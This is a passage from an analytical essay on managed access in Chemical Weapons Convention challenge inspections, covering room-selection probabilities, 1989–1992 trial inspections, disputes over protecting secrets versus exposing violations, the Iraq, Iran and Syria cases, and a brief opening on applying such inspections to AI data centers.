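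Suppose one of the laboratory's 15 rooms is incriminating, and after the walk the inspectors think there is a 50% chance that it is the high-security area, which is treated here as a single room for simplicity. The remaining 50% is split evenly among the other 14 rooms. If the inspectors choose the high-security room and any four others, they have a 64% chance of finding the incriminating one, compared with 33% if they choose five at random. If they could keep checking rooms until they found it, starting with the high-security room, they would need fewer than five checks on average, compared with eight in a random order.

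A clever host can change the probabilities that this calculation treats as fixed. If D.I.R.E. knows that inspectors go for guarded doors, it can put a guard outside an innocent room and do the forbidden work in an ordinary one. A host can also make its hiding place impossible to guess. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017), a mathematical study of hiding and searching, finds that when every location takes the same effort to search, the hider does best by choosing at random among all the possible arrangements. Guessing how the host thinks doesn't help against this strategy, so the inspectors need physical signs that are hard to fake or conceal, such as heavy ventilation in a room that is supposed to be an office.

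A lottery does not depend on reading such signs correctly. If the inspectors draw five rooms out of 15, each room has a one in three chance of inspection, no matter where D.I.R.E. hides things or how well it deceives the inspectors. A lottery is therefore better when the rooms look alike or the host has had time to plant misleading clues. An informed choice is better when the inspectors have good intelligence or see something the host could not easily have staged.

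Inspectors can also combine the two. At Chamberlain, they could have chosen the high-security room and drawn the other four by lot from the remaining 14. Each ordinary room would still have had a 29% chance of inspection, compared with 33% in a full lottery, and the most suspicious room would have been certain to be inspected. For inspectors, this seems clearly better than the draw they accepted.

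D.I.R.E. might have had honest reasons to object. The most suspicious room in a building is often also the most secret, and a lottery leaves it closed two times out of three. Walking past the open doors would also have shown the inspectors the layout of the whole laboratory, though D.I.R.E. could have limited what they learned by covering equipment first or letting only one inspector make the walk. At the air force station, opening every bunker would have shown the inspectors how many held nuclear weapons, the number the hosts most wanted to hide. Fair selection did not require this, because choosing among closed doors had already given every bunker the same chance of a visit.

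## What the trial inspections tested and found

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so most of what governments know about how one would work comes from trial inspections. They were already holding these by 1989, while diplomats in Geneva were still writing the treaty. A trial at a real site can show whether the hosts keep their secrets and whether the inspectors finish in time. To test whether inspectors would catch a violation, someone has to hide one at the site beforehand.

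### Trials before the treaty

Britain held six practice inspections at government sites, including the nuclear weapons store and the component factory where it tried random selective access. A defence minister told the UK Parliament that the aims were to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its legitimate security interests and to draw lessons for the negotiations, but did not list detecting violations among them.

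In July 1990 the United Kingdom submitted *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 25-page analysis of the results, to the Conference on Disarmament. According to Greco, the British used random selective access in four trials at military sites and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even at nuclear weapons stores. The other two trials were presumably the early ones in which, as Cooper describes, frustrated inspectors had to argue for access to every building. If later inspections went more smoothly, the new procedure may be only part of the reason, because the hosts had also gained practice by the time they adopted it.

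Other governments held trials too. In June 1990 the Conference on Disarmament received East Germany's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant*. In July it received East Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection*, which concerned a military site, and Czechoslovakia's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility*. West Germany reported a second trial to the Conference that year, and Spain reported one in June 1992. An online catalogue, CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists a 26-page report from February 1991 on two joint British-German trials.

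France held its first trial, an exploratory one, on 6 and 7 June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that was "not particularly sensitive", according to the news chronology that follows Cooper's article. France's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) reached the Conference in August and concluded that more trials were necessary. This was sensible, because a trial at a depot with few secrets is a weak test of how well the rules protect them.

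The same chronology records that American and Soviet negotiators reached preliminary agreement in August 1990 on two trial inspections between their countries. A trial between governments that have reason to suspect each other is a harder test than one in which a government inspects itself. Nearly all the trials of this period took place before negotiators agreed on the 108-hour deadline for access, so they could not test it.

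### Six hours at a German ammunition depot

The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) describes an inspection of a West German air force ammunition depot in August 1989. The depot covered about 150 hectares and had about 35 ammunition stores and service buildings, an office and living area, a technical area, and several road and rail gates. Of the five inspectors, two were chemical weapons specialists who did the inspecting, one knew how depots work, and two checked the unit's safety measures. An officer played the observer from the accusing state.

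The depot's staff had known for a few days that the inspectors were coming. After the commander briefed them, the inspectors asked questions in quick succession, partly to see how the staff reacted. The escort refused to answer questions about guards and manpower because these had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspectors had every gate except the main one closed. The German officials warned that this would take much more time and staff in a real inspection of a large site.

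The inspectors then toured the depot by bus and marked on a plan the buildings they wanted to see. They looked at what the staff wore, how the buildings were constructed and how the depot treated its liquid waste. They also looked for stunted vegetation, which might point to a leak.

The inspectors then walked to the administrative area and checked the medical station, workshops, stores and scrapyard. People who handle chemical shells need protective clothing, rescue equipment and medical supplies, and some of these are likely to turn up in a clinic or on a scrap heap. The German officials called such clues "secondary indicators" and were surprised at how clear a picture the inspectors had before they looked at any ammunition.

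In the ammunition area the team split into two groups and examined the repair unit, the unit that handled incoming and outgoing goods, and two ammunition stores. Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers, and the inspectors could not have examined it without damaging the seals. At the end, the ammunition experts explained how X-rays could reveal a shell's contents and how a stethoscope could detect liquid inside it. They did not try the equipment, and the report recommended doing so to find out how long these checks would take. The team stopped after about six hours because it expected to learn nothing else important.

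The Federal Republic of Germany concluded that an inspection like this could dispel the suspicion of chemical weapons "with sufficient certainty" and without revealing sensitive information. That conclusion depends heavily on the secondary indicators, because the inspectors examined at most four of about 35 buildings in the ammunition area. If one building had held chemical shells, inspectors choosing four at random would have missed it 89% of the time.

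The indicators can make up for this if chemical weapons change a depot's daily operations, as they probably would where staff regularly moved and repaired chemical shells. But a government could put sealed crates in a single bunker, leave them alone and tell the staff that the crates held ordinary ammunition. The clinic would then need no special supplies, and the staff could answer rapid questions calmly because they would believe their answers.

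The trial could not show how often inspectors would miss such a stockpile. As far as the report indicates, the depot was not hiding one, so the inspectors reached the right answer, but they would have reached the same answer by simply believing the commander.

### Samples and secrets at chemical plants

After government sites, Britain turned to the chemical industry. It carried out a full practice inspection at a large, complex plant and a follow-up visit to a smaller, more specialised one. The British report is in a Conference on Disarmament (1991) volume of documents.

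The companies worried more about how much the inspectors would learn in total than about any single question. Individual employees were unsure what they could reveal. The British thought this could make them too cautious and suggested that one senior employee, or a small group, accompany the inspectors and answer all their questions. This would make the answers more consistent, but it would also keep inspectors from talking with other staff. Tucker's experts thought that people might be more forthcoming in an informal setting than in a formal interview.

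Sampling was harder at the plants than at military sites because strict safety rules applied to hazardous materials and the work required certificates and trained plant staff. At the first plant, the inspectors used flow charts to follow one product through the production line and choose the best places to sample. They wanted to confirm that the plant was making what it claimed and that no controlled chemicals were present.

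The company objected to two of these places because a detailed analysis of samples from them could have revealed the ingredients of a reaction. A competitor who obtained the results might then have worked out how the process operated. The inspectors let the company analyse the samples in its own laboratory while they watched closely, which satisfied both sides.

Having the plant's chemists analyze samples while inspectors watched was a good solution if the staff were honest, but dishonest chemists could swap a sample, set an instrument to miss something, or run the wrong test. Tucker's experts thought that using a plant's own equipment could save a great deal of time, but that inspectors could trust the results only if they kept full control of the analysis. Watching closely may not amount to full control. Inspectors could improve the check by including a sample whose contents only they knew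 and seeing whether the laboratory identified it correctly.

The British also suggested tests that would reveal only certain elements. One test separates the chemicals in a sample and passes them through a flame, where phosphorus and sulphur, found in many of the older agents, give off characteristic light. A negative result could rule out many agents without revealing what else the sample contained, although the British acknowledged that the method would not always work.

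Practical advice from these trials included having at least three people in a sampling team. Long-handled dippers and extending vapour samplers would help the team reach awkward places, and gravity meters could help it detect underground systems. Inspectors who already knew how to use breathing apparatus and protective suits would not have to stop for training at the plant, which the British thought the hosts could use to obstruct and delay the inspection. The British therefore proposed international safety standards. In August 1992 Britain submitted a 17-page paper on safety rules for inspections, according to CBW Events.

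Hosting the inspectors cost the companies little directly, but stopping production or missing deliveries could have been expensive. If inspectors asked to halt a process, the British thought the company should explain the difficulty and offer an alternative, such as samples from an adjacent area, readings from the control instruments or access to the waste outflow. They would also have allowed trucks to keep moving, subject to random checks.

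Another Conference on Disarmament document from June 1991 describes a more relaxed trial, in which inspectors spent three days at a company's plant after a preliminary meeting a week earlier. They all signed a promise to keep what they learned confidential. The company let them look around without restriction and analysed samples whenever and wherever they asked, which satisfied them that the plant was legitimate. Even with this cooperation, they expected that many real inspections would need more samples and stricter analysis, with procedures, facilities and even staff clearly separate from the plant's own, which is a reason for caution about the British solution.

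These inspectors also thought that no legitimate firm was likely to object seriously to handing over exhaustive technical documents. The British trial suggests that this was too optimistic, because the company there seriously objected to two samples for a reason unrelated to chemical weapons. An inspector who treated that objection as a sign of guilt would have been wrong.

The British conceded that a violation might be harder to detect at a chemical plant than at a military site, but they thought a wide-ranging inspection of equipment and records would create "a significant risk of discovery". This is plausible, since a company hiding a violation would have to make its stocks, invoices and production logs agree. However, it is a judgement about what would happen, and the British conclusions include no example of inspectors uncovering a violation.

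### Walker's lessons

For the Washington workshop in 2002, John Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, drew lessons from the trials at government sites. Tucker prints them as two lists, one for hosts and one for inspectors.

Walker's best-known claim is that hosts can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They can limit that access, but only if they have prepared the site carefully. Hosts who have already decided what to cover and which rooms to offer can respond to a request within minutes. Without that preparation, they will probably make an innocent site look guilty by refusing before they have considered what access they could offer.

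The claim is easier to accept for British government buildings than as a universal rule, since American commanders must keep inspectors out of warships' nuclear propulsion spaces altogether. Even where inspectors are given access, they may learn nothing about the accusation from a minute in the doorway.

Walker thought hosts should answer questions accurately or not at all. If they do not know an answer, they should find it out rather than give a wrong or incomplete one, because inspectors look for contradictions and cannot tell an honest mistake from a failed lie. Records that the site already keeps to comply with domestic laws can help, since the hosts did not create them for the inspection. Walker also recommended meeting the inspectors twice a day to deal with problems before they grew.

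In some trials, inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful, and felt that they were being led. Walker advised hosts to be proactive, "but not overly so", which is hard to apply without more detail. It may be useful to distinguish between helping inspectors go where they want and deciding where they go. A host who quickly finds the key to a door the team has chosen is helping. If the host has a full day's tour ready, the team will wonder what it leaves out, even though the host may have good reasons for planning it.

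Tucker's experts were less worried about this. They thought the hosts should end their opening briefing by proposing an inspection plan with convenient routes and times, and that inspectors should not assume the plan was a trick. The two views are compatible as long as the inspectors feel free to ignore the plan.

Walker's advice to inspectors was mainly about using their 84 hours well. They should visit only the places relevant to the accusation, look for evidence that supports or contradicts what their hosts say, follow records from one document to the next, and ask for an explanation when something does not fit. They should not let the equipment dominate the inspection, which is a danger when setting up a laboratory takes hours and each measurement seems to offer a definite answer. A team that is too pushy creates tension, as does a defensive host.

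Walker also warned inspectors to watch for evasion by the host, because important clues are easy to miss. It is unclear from the printed list whether this warning arose because hosts in some British trials had deliberately concealed something, or only because inspectors had overlooked ordinary features of innocent sites.

The trials provide some evidence about false suspicion, because British inspectors came to suspect both hosts who resisted and hosts who were too helpful. This is a reason for caution about the German practice of treating staff reactions as a first sign of concealment. Staff may be nervous because they are hiding chemical weapons, or simply because they dislike being questioned by strangers in front of their commander.

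### The observer, the briefings and the language barrier

Tucker reports that by 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had conducted trial challenge inspections. OPCW representatives took part in some of them. Several of the problems Tucker's experts remembered had little to do with chemistry.

In one British trial, the organisers gave the person playing the accusing state's observer a secret list of intelligence to gather. The observer pursued this energetically, and the hosts responded by keeping the observer in a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused the hosts of concealing essential information.

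The hosts had correctly identified a spy, but they could not easily explain this to the public without seeming to hide something. Tucker's experts concluded that an observer should see and learn enough to certify that the inspectors had done a thorough job. The hosts might let the observer attend meetings and visit ordinary parts of the site, but not enter rooms where a glance could reveal a secret. The West German officials had already asked negotiators to define exactly how much an observer could see and ask. The finished treaty leaves much of this to the inspected state, so the same dispute could arise in a real inspection.

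Tucker's experts ranked the opening briefings in exercises at American military sites among the worst they knew of, because the hosts tended to make them as uninformative as possible. Some of the best briefings came from chemical companies during routine inspections.

The briefing is the hosts' best chance to explain things that will otherwise look suspicious, though an officer may understandably prefer to say little to foreign inspectors. Tucker gives the example of a site that keeps chlorine in one-ton containers. Chlorine has many lawful uses but was also a weapon in the First World War, so inspectors who find the containers without an explanation may spend hours on them. The hosts can prepare and vet a briefing in advance, which makes it safer than improvised answers later. If they say little in the briefing, the inspectors will ask their questions in the corridors, where the hosts have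 less control over the discussion.

In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. An inspector could therefore miss whether the plant makes a chemical or only stores it. An inspector could also mistake a poor translation for an evasive answer, or the reverse.

A national trial in which everyone speaks the same language would not have revealed the language barrier. The OPCW had few interpreters who understood technical vocabulary, and it could not simply add outside linguists to an inspection team because the treaty requires a lengthy approval process first. Tucker's experts did not want the team to depend entirely on interpreters supplied by the state under suspicion. They suggested that the OPCW could hire translators to work on documents and recordings sent from the site, which would help with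 a production log but not with a conversation in a noisy workshop.

### How much the trials prove

The trials give fairly good evidence that prepared hosts can admit inspectors to sensitive sites while still controlling what the inspectors see. Some of the tests were demanding. One British team at a site that made nuclear weapon components included a nuclear scientist, and another trial had an observer with orders to spy. According to Tucker, a main purpose of the British exercises was to develop ways of protecting national security and intelligence information.

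On the published evidence, the trials tested the protection of secrets better than they tested whether inspectors would catch a violation. Cooper's article, the West German report and Walker's lessons do not mention a hidden violation for the inspectors to find, though a trial could still have included one. The published conclusions about detection rest mainly on participants' judgement, and no account gives the number of planted violations that inspectors found or missed.

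The hosts had also agreed to take part and could choose a convenient site, advantages that inspectors in a real case might not want them to have. Governments wrote their own reports and submitted them to the conference where they were debating the rules they had tested. Britain was promoting managed access, and West Germany wanted intrusive inspections, so both had reason to welcome the finding that inspectors could do their job without exposing secrets. The finding may still be right, but it would carry more weight if inspectors from a sceptical government had written the report.

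Another weakness of the trials is that their teams had only about ten people. The five Germans spent six hours at their depot, or about 30 inspector-hours. A team of 30, with each member inspecting for 28 of the 84 hours, would have 840 inspector-hours. A larger team could open many more buildings, but it would also need more escorts, vehicles and interpreters, and someone would have to combine the findings of a dozen small groups. The trials had not tested these problems, so the Washington workshop examined them on paper.

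A Norwegian exercise reported in the same Conference on Disarmament volume tested detection more directly, although it rehearsed a different kind of investigation, into whether chemical weapons had been used. Norwegian researchers staged a mock chemical attack on an air base and collected samples afterwards. They also added real chemical warfare agents to soil, sand, water and protective clothing in a laboratory, left these samples out in the weather at the base, and put them through the same procedure as the others. Because they knew what they had added, they could check the results against it.

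Organisers of a trial challenge inspection could hide a crate of dummy shells containing no real agent in a bunker, or slip a false purchase order into a plant's records, and tell only an umpire. The hosts would then try to keep it hidden during the inspection, using the covers, delays and limits on access that the treaty allows. In some trials the organisers should hide nothing, because inspectors who know there is always something to find will search differently.

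Measuring the detection rate would take many such trials. If inspectors have a chance p of finding any one planted violation, their chance of finding k in a row is p^k. Inspectors with a detection rate of only 61% would therefore find six out of six about once in 20 attempts. To rule out a rate below 80% with the same confidence, they would need to find 14 out of 14, and the result would still apply only to violations like the ones the organisers had thought of hiding.

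## Whether managed access protects secrets and still exposes violations

The trial inspections tested the protection of secrets better than the detection of violations, so supporters and opponents of the treaty had to argue about whether managed access could do both. The supporters' case rests on three premises:

1. A state can usually keep unrelated secrets apart from the evidence of whether it has chemical weapons.
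2. An honest state can therefore dispel a suspicion without giving those secrets away.
3. A dishonest state will either leave anomalies for the inspectors to find or visibly obstruct them.

If all of these premises are true, an inspection helps other governments tell honest states from dishonest ones while revealing few secrets. Each premise is partly true.

### Keeping secrets apart from the evidence

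Separating a state's secrets from the evidence is hardest when inspectors take chemical samples. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, of several mock inspections at industrial and government sites. The study found that inspectors could easily learn classified information. In one experiment, a full analysis of samples taken outside a rocket propellant plant revealed classified ingredients, including the additives that control how fast the propellant burns. Covering the equipment indoors would not have protected this information, because the team took samples only outside.

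US officials replied that the finished treaty had largely fixed this problem, because a state can limit testing of samples from inside the perimeter to chemicals on the Schedules. The committee pointed out that inspectors may also take samples at the perimeter. It concluded that some loss of classified or commercial secrets was likely, "at least through perimeter monitoring".

A state could reduce the risk by moving the perimeter farther out, but a state hiding a nerve agent plant could do the same. The propellant experiment is also encouraging, because if samples from outside a building can reveal a rocket fuel, they may also reveal a nerve agent, unless the plant's operators have cleaned up first.

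Another trial took place in September 1990 at a plant in Luling, Louisiana, where the chemical company Monsanto made a herbicide containing phosphorus. The organisers asked a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant to join the inspection team and collect as many trade secrets as possible. The engineer worked out part of the production process by looking around and auditing the plant's records. Officials told the committee that the test was unrealistic because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

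A company that withholds its records from a spy also withholds them from the inspectors who need them. Officials and some chemical engineers disagreed about how much someone could learn from the equipment itself. The engineers thought a plant's layout and the size and shape of its reactors could be enough to reveal a process. The officials thought the valuable secrets were mostly temperatures, pressures and catalysts, which a company can hide by covering control panels and limiting samples.

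The premise that managed access can protect secrets and still expose violations is most convincing when the secrets have nothing to do with chemistry, as with the number of warheads in a bunker or the shape of a radar. It is least convincing at chemical plants and laboratories, where the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a violation.

Protecting secrets also takes a lot of preparation. An earlier working group had told the US National Security Council that sites unrelated to chemical weapons could cope with challenge inspections, "but only with great difficulty and security costs". By 1994 the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency had spent nearly 5,000 working days on at least 118 exercises and mock inspections. The committee was satisfied that the government was taking all reasonable steps to protect classified information, though it expected some to leak.

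It was less satisfied with the help for private companies. Official seminars attracted 110 companies in 1993 and 142 in 1994, but an industry representative warned that an overwhelming number of the affected companies did not understand what the treaty meant for them. A company that lost a secret would also struggle to get compensation. Officials had decided against a government insurance scheme, largely because a company would have difficulty proving that an inspector had leaked anything.

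In 1996 the Heritage Foundation cited an estimate that inspections could cost American business more than $1 billion a year if the treaty failed to protect confidential information. That figure covers the whole inspection system, including routine visits to chemical plants, so it is weak evidence about managed access in challenge inspections.

### Clearing an honest state

A state that can protect its secrets during an inspection may still be unable to show that it is innocent. Tucker's experts warned that a vague accusation could leave doubts however well the hosts cooperated. If a government alleges only that someone is making nerve agents somewhere in a complex of 50 buildings, the hosts could open every building and other governments could still wonder whether the inspectors had missed something. If the accusation is that a particular bunker holds 100 tons of filled shells, the hosts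 can answer it by opening the bunker.

The experts also advised the requesting state to explain from the start that failing to find definitive proof of a violation would not necessarily mean the other state was complying. This is sensible for the accuser, since a clean result often proves little, but an honest state might reasonably ask why it should open its bases if nobody will accept the result.

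Masahiko Asada, a Japanese professor of international law, warned of the opposite problem, that an inspection might serve to declare a state innocent while other states still doubted it. Greengarden, a law student, quotes this warning in the 2019 article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both problems could arise from the same report if the inspected state's allies treated it as an acquittal and its rivals dismissed it. An honest state can therefore expect to persuade mainly the governments that have not already made up their minds.

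Managed access can also make an innocent state look worse. If the state covers half a laboratory, for example, it may strengthen the suspicion it was trying to dispel. Tucker's experts complained that people often wrongly portray managed access as a "panacea" for the conflict between inspectors' need for access and hosts' need for secrecy. They noted that only the inspected state asks for it and that it offers the inspectors "few if any benefits". Inspectors therefore naturally question its use and become suspicious when the limits seem excessive.

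The experts were right about inspectors who are already at the site, but managed access also helped inspectors get there. During the negotiations, some countries wanted a procedure for blocking frivolous requests. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the United States did not want others to be able to block its requests, and argued that managed access already gave enough protection against frivolous ones. As a compromise, the Executive Council can stop an inspection only with a three-quarters majority. Without managed access, governments would probably have insisted on a stronger power to block inspections, and inspectors learn less when they are kept out than when they are let in but some equipment is covered.

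### Catching a dishonest state

The US officials who defended the treaty told the committee that a violator was unlikely to let inspectors find a "smoking gun" under any system of challenge inspections. Tucker's experts agreed. They thought a government with filled shells in a bunker would almost certainly keep inspectors out of it, because being caught would do it more political damage than refusing to cooperate. They expected inspectors to find at most a "whiff of cordite". The case for managed access therefore depends on what other governments conclude from anomalies and obstruction.

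The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the government on the treaty, argued that a cheat could deny inspectors only "definitive evidence", and only by "abusing" the managed access rules. A study for the agency added that a complete weapons programme involves research, testing, production, filling, storage and military training, which gives outsiders more chances to notice it. This is a good reason to think that a large programme would eventually attract suspicion, but a weaker reason to think that a single challenge inspection would expose it, because inspectors might visit only the warehouse.

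It is also hard to tell when a state is abusing the rules, because honest and dishonest states can both cite national security to deny inspectors access. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation if innocent states rarely refuse.

Suppose other governments initially see a 50% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would keep a certain room closed 80% of the time. If innocent states would keep such a room closed 40% of the time, a closed door raises that chance to 67%, but if they would do so only 10% of the time, it rises to 89%. So the easier it is for innocent states to open rooms without losing secrets, the more suspicious a closed room becomes. Good covers for sensitive equipment and careful preparation can therefore help inspectors as well as hosts.

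The treaty's opponents thought this kind of evidence would not be enough. In its 1996 paper, the Heritage Foundation concluded that compliance "cannot be adequately verified". It quoted contractors for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, who had written in a 1991 report that detecting most types of cheating was "highly unlikely, if not impossible". It also quoted James Woolsey, who as director of the CIA had told senators in 1994 that he did not have high confidence in America's ability to detect violations, especially small ones.

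The opponents also thought that missing a violation would be very dangerous, because the United States would have destroyed its own chemical weapons while a country that cheated would keep an advantage it might use in a war. The Heritage Foundation considered the American weapons a valuable deterrent. Senator John Glenn, in remarks attached to the committee's report, replied that chemical defences and overwhelming conventional forces would deter such attacks without an American chemical arsenal.

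The committee largely shared the opponents' pessimism about detection, accepting the intelligence agencies' view that they would struggle to identify a sophisticated and determined violation, particularly a small one. But it thought on-site inspections might well produce evidence on "some occasions" if the inspectors were determined, well trained and well equipped, and if governments gave them accurate and timely leads. It also wanted the United States to press other states about suspicious behaviour without waiting for proof.

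Senator John Kerry argued that the most important intelligence question was whether the treaty would make it easier or harder to monitor foreign chemical weapons programmes, which American agencies had to monitor anyway. An intelligence official had testified that the treaty would be "a net plus" for this work, despite low confidence in many monitoring tasks. Kerry's comparison is a better test of whether to join the treaty than the Heritage Foundation's demand for adequate verification, but it does not show that managed access would expose a violation.

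### The comparison with Iraq

The UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show what inspectors can do without managed access. The UN teams could arrive without notice, return to sites repeatedly, and freely take photographs, collect samples and read documents. They also had strong American support. An OPCW team, by contrast, may have to wait up to 108 hours for access, negotiate what it sees and leave after 84 hours.

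With these wider rights, the UN inspectors found much that Iraq had tried to hide. The committee quoted Karen Jansen, the former inspection leader, who listed equipment for enriching uranium, missile warheads and launchers, and chemical weapons that Iraq had left out of its first declaration. The inspectors found no biological weapons at that stage, but they learned enough to judge how far the Iraqi programme had advanced. Jansen thought it short-sighted to insist on conclusive proof.

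But American intelligence analysts doubted that even these inspections would fully account for Iraq's chemical weapons, so an inspection might fail for reasons other than managed access.

The committee suggested that other cases might be easier because not every cheat would be as determined or sophisticated as Iraq, which also knew that inspectors could return at any time. However, those return visits also let the UN teams follow up a discrepancy months later, which an OPCW team cannot easily do. As Greengarden points out, the treaty does not limit how many challenge inspections a state may request, but some government would have to be willing to make the accusation again.

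Iraq also shows that a state can behave suspiciously without having the weapons it is suspected of having. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had deceived the inspectors and could not account for everything it had made, but these gaps did not mean that it still had a chemical arsenal in 2003. Inspectors who report anomalies therefore need to say what else could explain them.

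### Accusations without inspections

None of these arguments has been tested in practice, because no government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Tucker recorded that nobody had done so by August 2002, more than five years after the treaty took effect. In 2019, Greengarden was still urging the United States to make the "first ever" request. The OPCW had by then carried out more than 6,600 routine inspections. Governments have nevertheless accused others of violations. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaking the treaty at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay.

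The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention. In 2000, according to Greengarden, it alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and had several thousand metric tons of agent, some of it already in weapons. Iran denied cheating, and the United States did not request an inspection. In January 2002 John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns, but no request followed. A stockpile that large would be hard to hide under covers if inspectors reached the right site. The United States either did not know the right site or had other reasons for not naming it.

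Syria seems an even stronger case. Researchers documented at least 336 chemical attacks during its civil war and attributed about 98% of them to President Bashar al-Assad's government, which joined the treaty in 2013. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including 76 at the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

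Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. If they knew enough to aim missiles at particular buildings, they knew enough to give inspectors the coordinates. They probably also had enough allies on the Executive Council to keep it from blocking the request.

That argument shows that they could have requested an inspection of Barzah, but not that the inspection would have found anything. OPCW inspectors had already visited the site twice in 2017, under an Executive Council decision that called for "unfettered access" to every building and room. Syria postponed the first visit, and more than five weeks passed between the first notice and the team's arrival. The inspectors did not see every area. On the second visit, in November, they found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and saw no activity that violated the treaty.

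Greengarden suspects that Syria was keeping chlorine at Barzah and had time to move or hide it before the first visit. A challenge inspection could have come with much less warning. But chlorine is not on the Schedules and has many lawful uses. Under managed access, Syria could have limited the chemical tests to the Schedules, so the inspectors would have had to find the cylinders themselves and then show what Syria meant to do with them. The case for forcing an inspection became much weaker after Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities began to cooperate with the OPCW.

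Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using toxic chemicals since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from a trench in Ukraine contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine had asked the OPCW for help, and it did not need a challenge inspection to have samples from its own front line tested. Either country would need a challenge inspection to send inspectors to a site in the other, such as a Russian depot or a Ukrainian laboratory, but neither is publicly known to have requested one.

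### Why governments have not asked

One explanation is that governments have other ways to investigate. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW has handled many problems through quiet clarification, technical help and deadlines set by the Executive Council. At the end of 1999, for instance, almost a third of the first declarations due from member states were still missing. The OPCW treated many such failures as administrative shortcomings and helped governments correct them. A challenge inspection would have been an excessive response to a missing declaration. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks this approach worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria.

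The treaty provides a separate kind of investigation for chemical attacks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the managed access rules do not apply to it and that inspectors may take any types and quantities of samples they consider necessary. In Syria the OPCW used a special fact-finding mission, which concluded that the attackers in Douma had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. These investigations probably made a challenge inspection seem less urgent. But as Greengarden points out, investigators of an attack generally examine the places it affected rather than the factory that supplied the chemicals. The investigations also do not explain the American inaction over Iran, since the accusation there concerned production and stockpiles.

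Another possible reason is fear of retaliation. The committee saw a "distinct possibility" that a country challenged by the United States would respond by demanding an inspection of an American site. Greengarden suggests that several governments could share the risk by making a request together, and that the Executive Council would block a retaliatory request as frivolous. The second suggestion is too optimistic, because blocking a request takes 31 votes within 12 hours, and the committee concluded that the United States could not rely on getting them.

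Managed access should reduce this fear, since it lets a government protect its secrets during a retaliatory inspection. A government that is still afraid may doubt that the protection is good enough, or may worry about losses that covering secret equipment does not prevent. The committee warned that an inspection could halt production at a plant, delay work at other sites that depended on it and cost a company or the Defense Department millions of dollars.

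The requesting government may also want to protect its intelligence sources. According to Tucker's experts, a request can be fairly vague, but inspectors need precise information to search effectively. The experts also expected that anything a government told the Executive Council would leak. Managed access makes this problem worse, because inspectors who may enter only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms need to know which room is suspicious. The requesting government may then have to reveal more intelligence, which could help the inspected state identify an informant or an intercepted telephone line.

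Greengarden thinks this was less of a concern in Syria because victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos online. The videos were useful evidence that attacks had taken place, but they did not show where the government stored its chemicals. The requesting state would probably still have needed secret intelligence to find the storage sites.

Of the possible explanations, fear of an inconclusive result is the one that managed access could cause most directly. A government that makes a serious accusation and gets a report of locked rooms and clean samples may look foolish or dishonest, while the accused state claims to have proved its innocence. Every room the inspectors cannot enter makes that outcome more likely, but so does every hour a guilty state has to move its weapons. The inspections in Iraq and at Barzah left doubts even though the inspectors had wider rights. Abolishing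 managed access would therefore reduce this fear without removing it. It would also increase the fear of retaliation, because governments would have less protection when they were inspected themselves.

Governments may also doubt that a clear finding would lead to punishment. The Heritage Foundation warned in 1996 that Russia and China could use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to block action over their own chemical weapons programmes. They later used them to protect another government, Syria's. After a joint UN-OPCW investigation blamed it for chemical attacks, Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia also vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. Managed access had nothing to do with these vetoes. OPCW members did penalise Syria by suspending its voting rights in 2021, but this was years after the attacks.

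Long disuse has become an obstacle to using challenge inspections. Tucker's experts thought that one or two a year would be healthy, and some wanted to make requests more routine. But they also warned that an unfounded request could be as damaging as no requests at all. Tucker argued, in a passage quoted by Greengarden, that the longer states leave the procedure unused, the more politically charged it becomes and the more proof a requesting state will need. The treaty requires only a concern about possible non-compliance. If governments now believe the first inspection must find a violation to be justified, managed access will discourage them more than it would if they treated inspections as a normal way to answer questions.

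## Managed access at AI data centers

Researchers who design treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea of challenge inspections from the chemical treaty. No AI treaty yet exists that would allow such inspections. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which is a much smaller step than admitting each other's inspectors. But the researchers' proposals are specific enough to show how well the chemical rules would work at AI data centers.

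Most of them concern data centers, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run AI models. A training run, the long calculation that produces a model, can use thousands of specialised AI chips for months. The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets roughly the size of a large refrigerator.

### What inspectors would check

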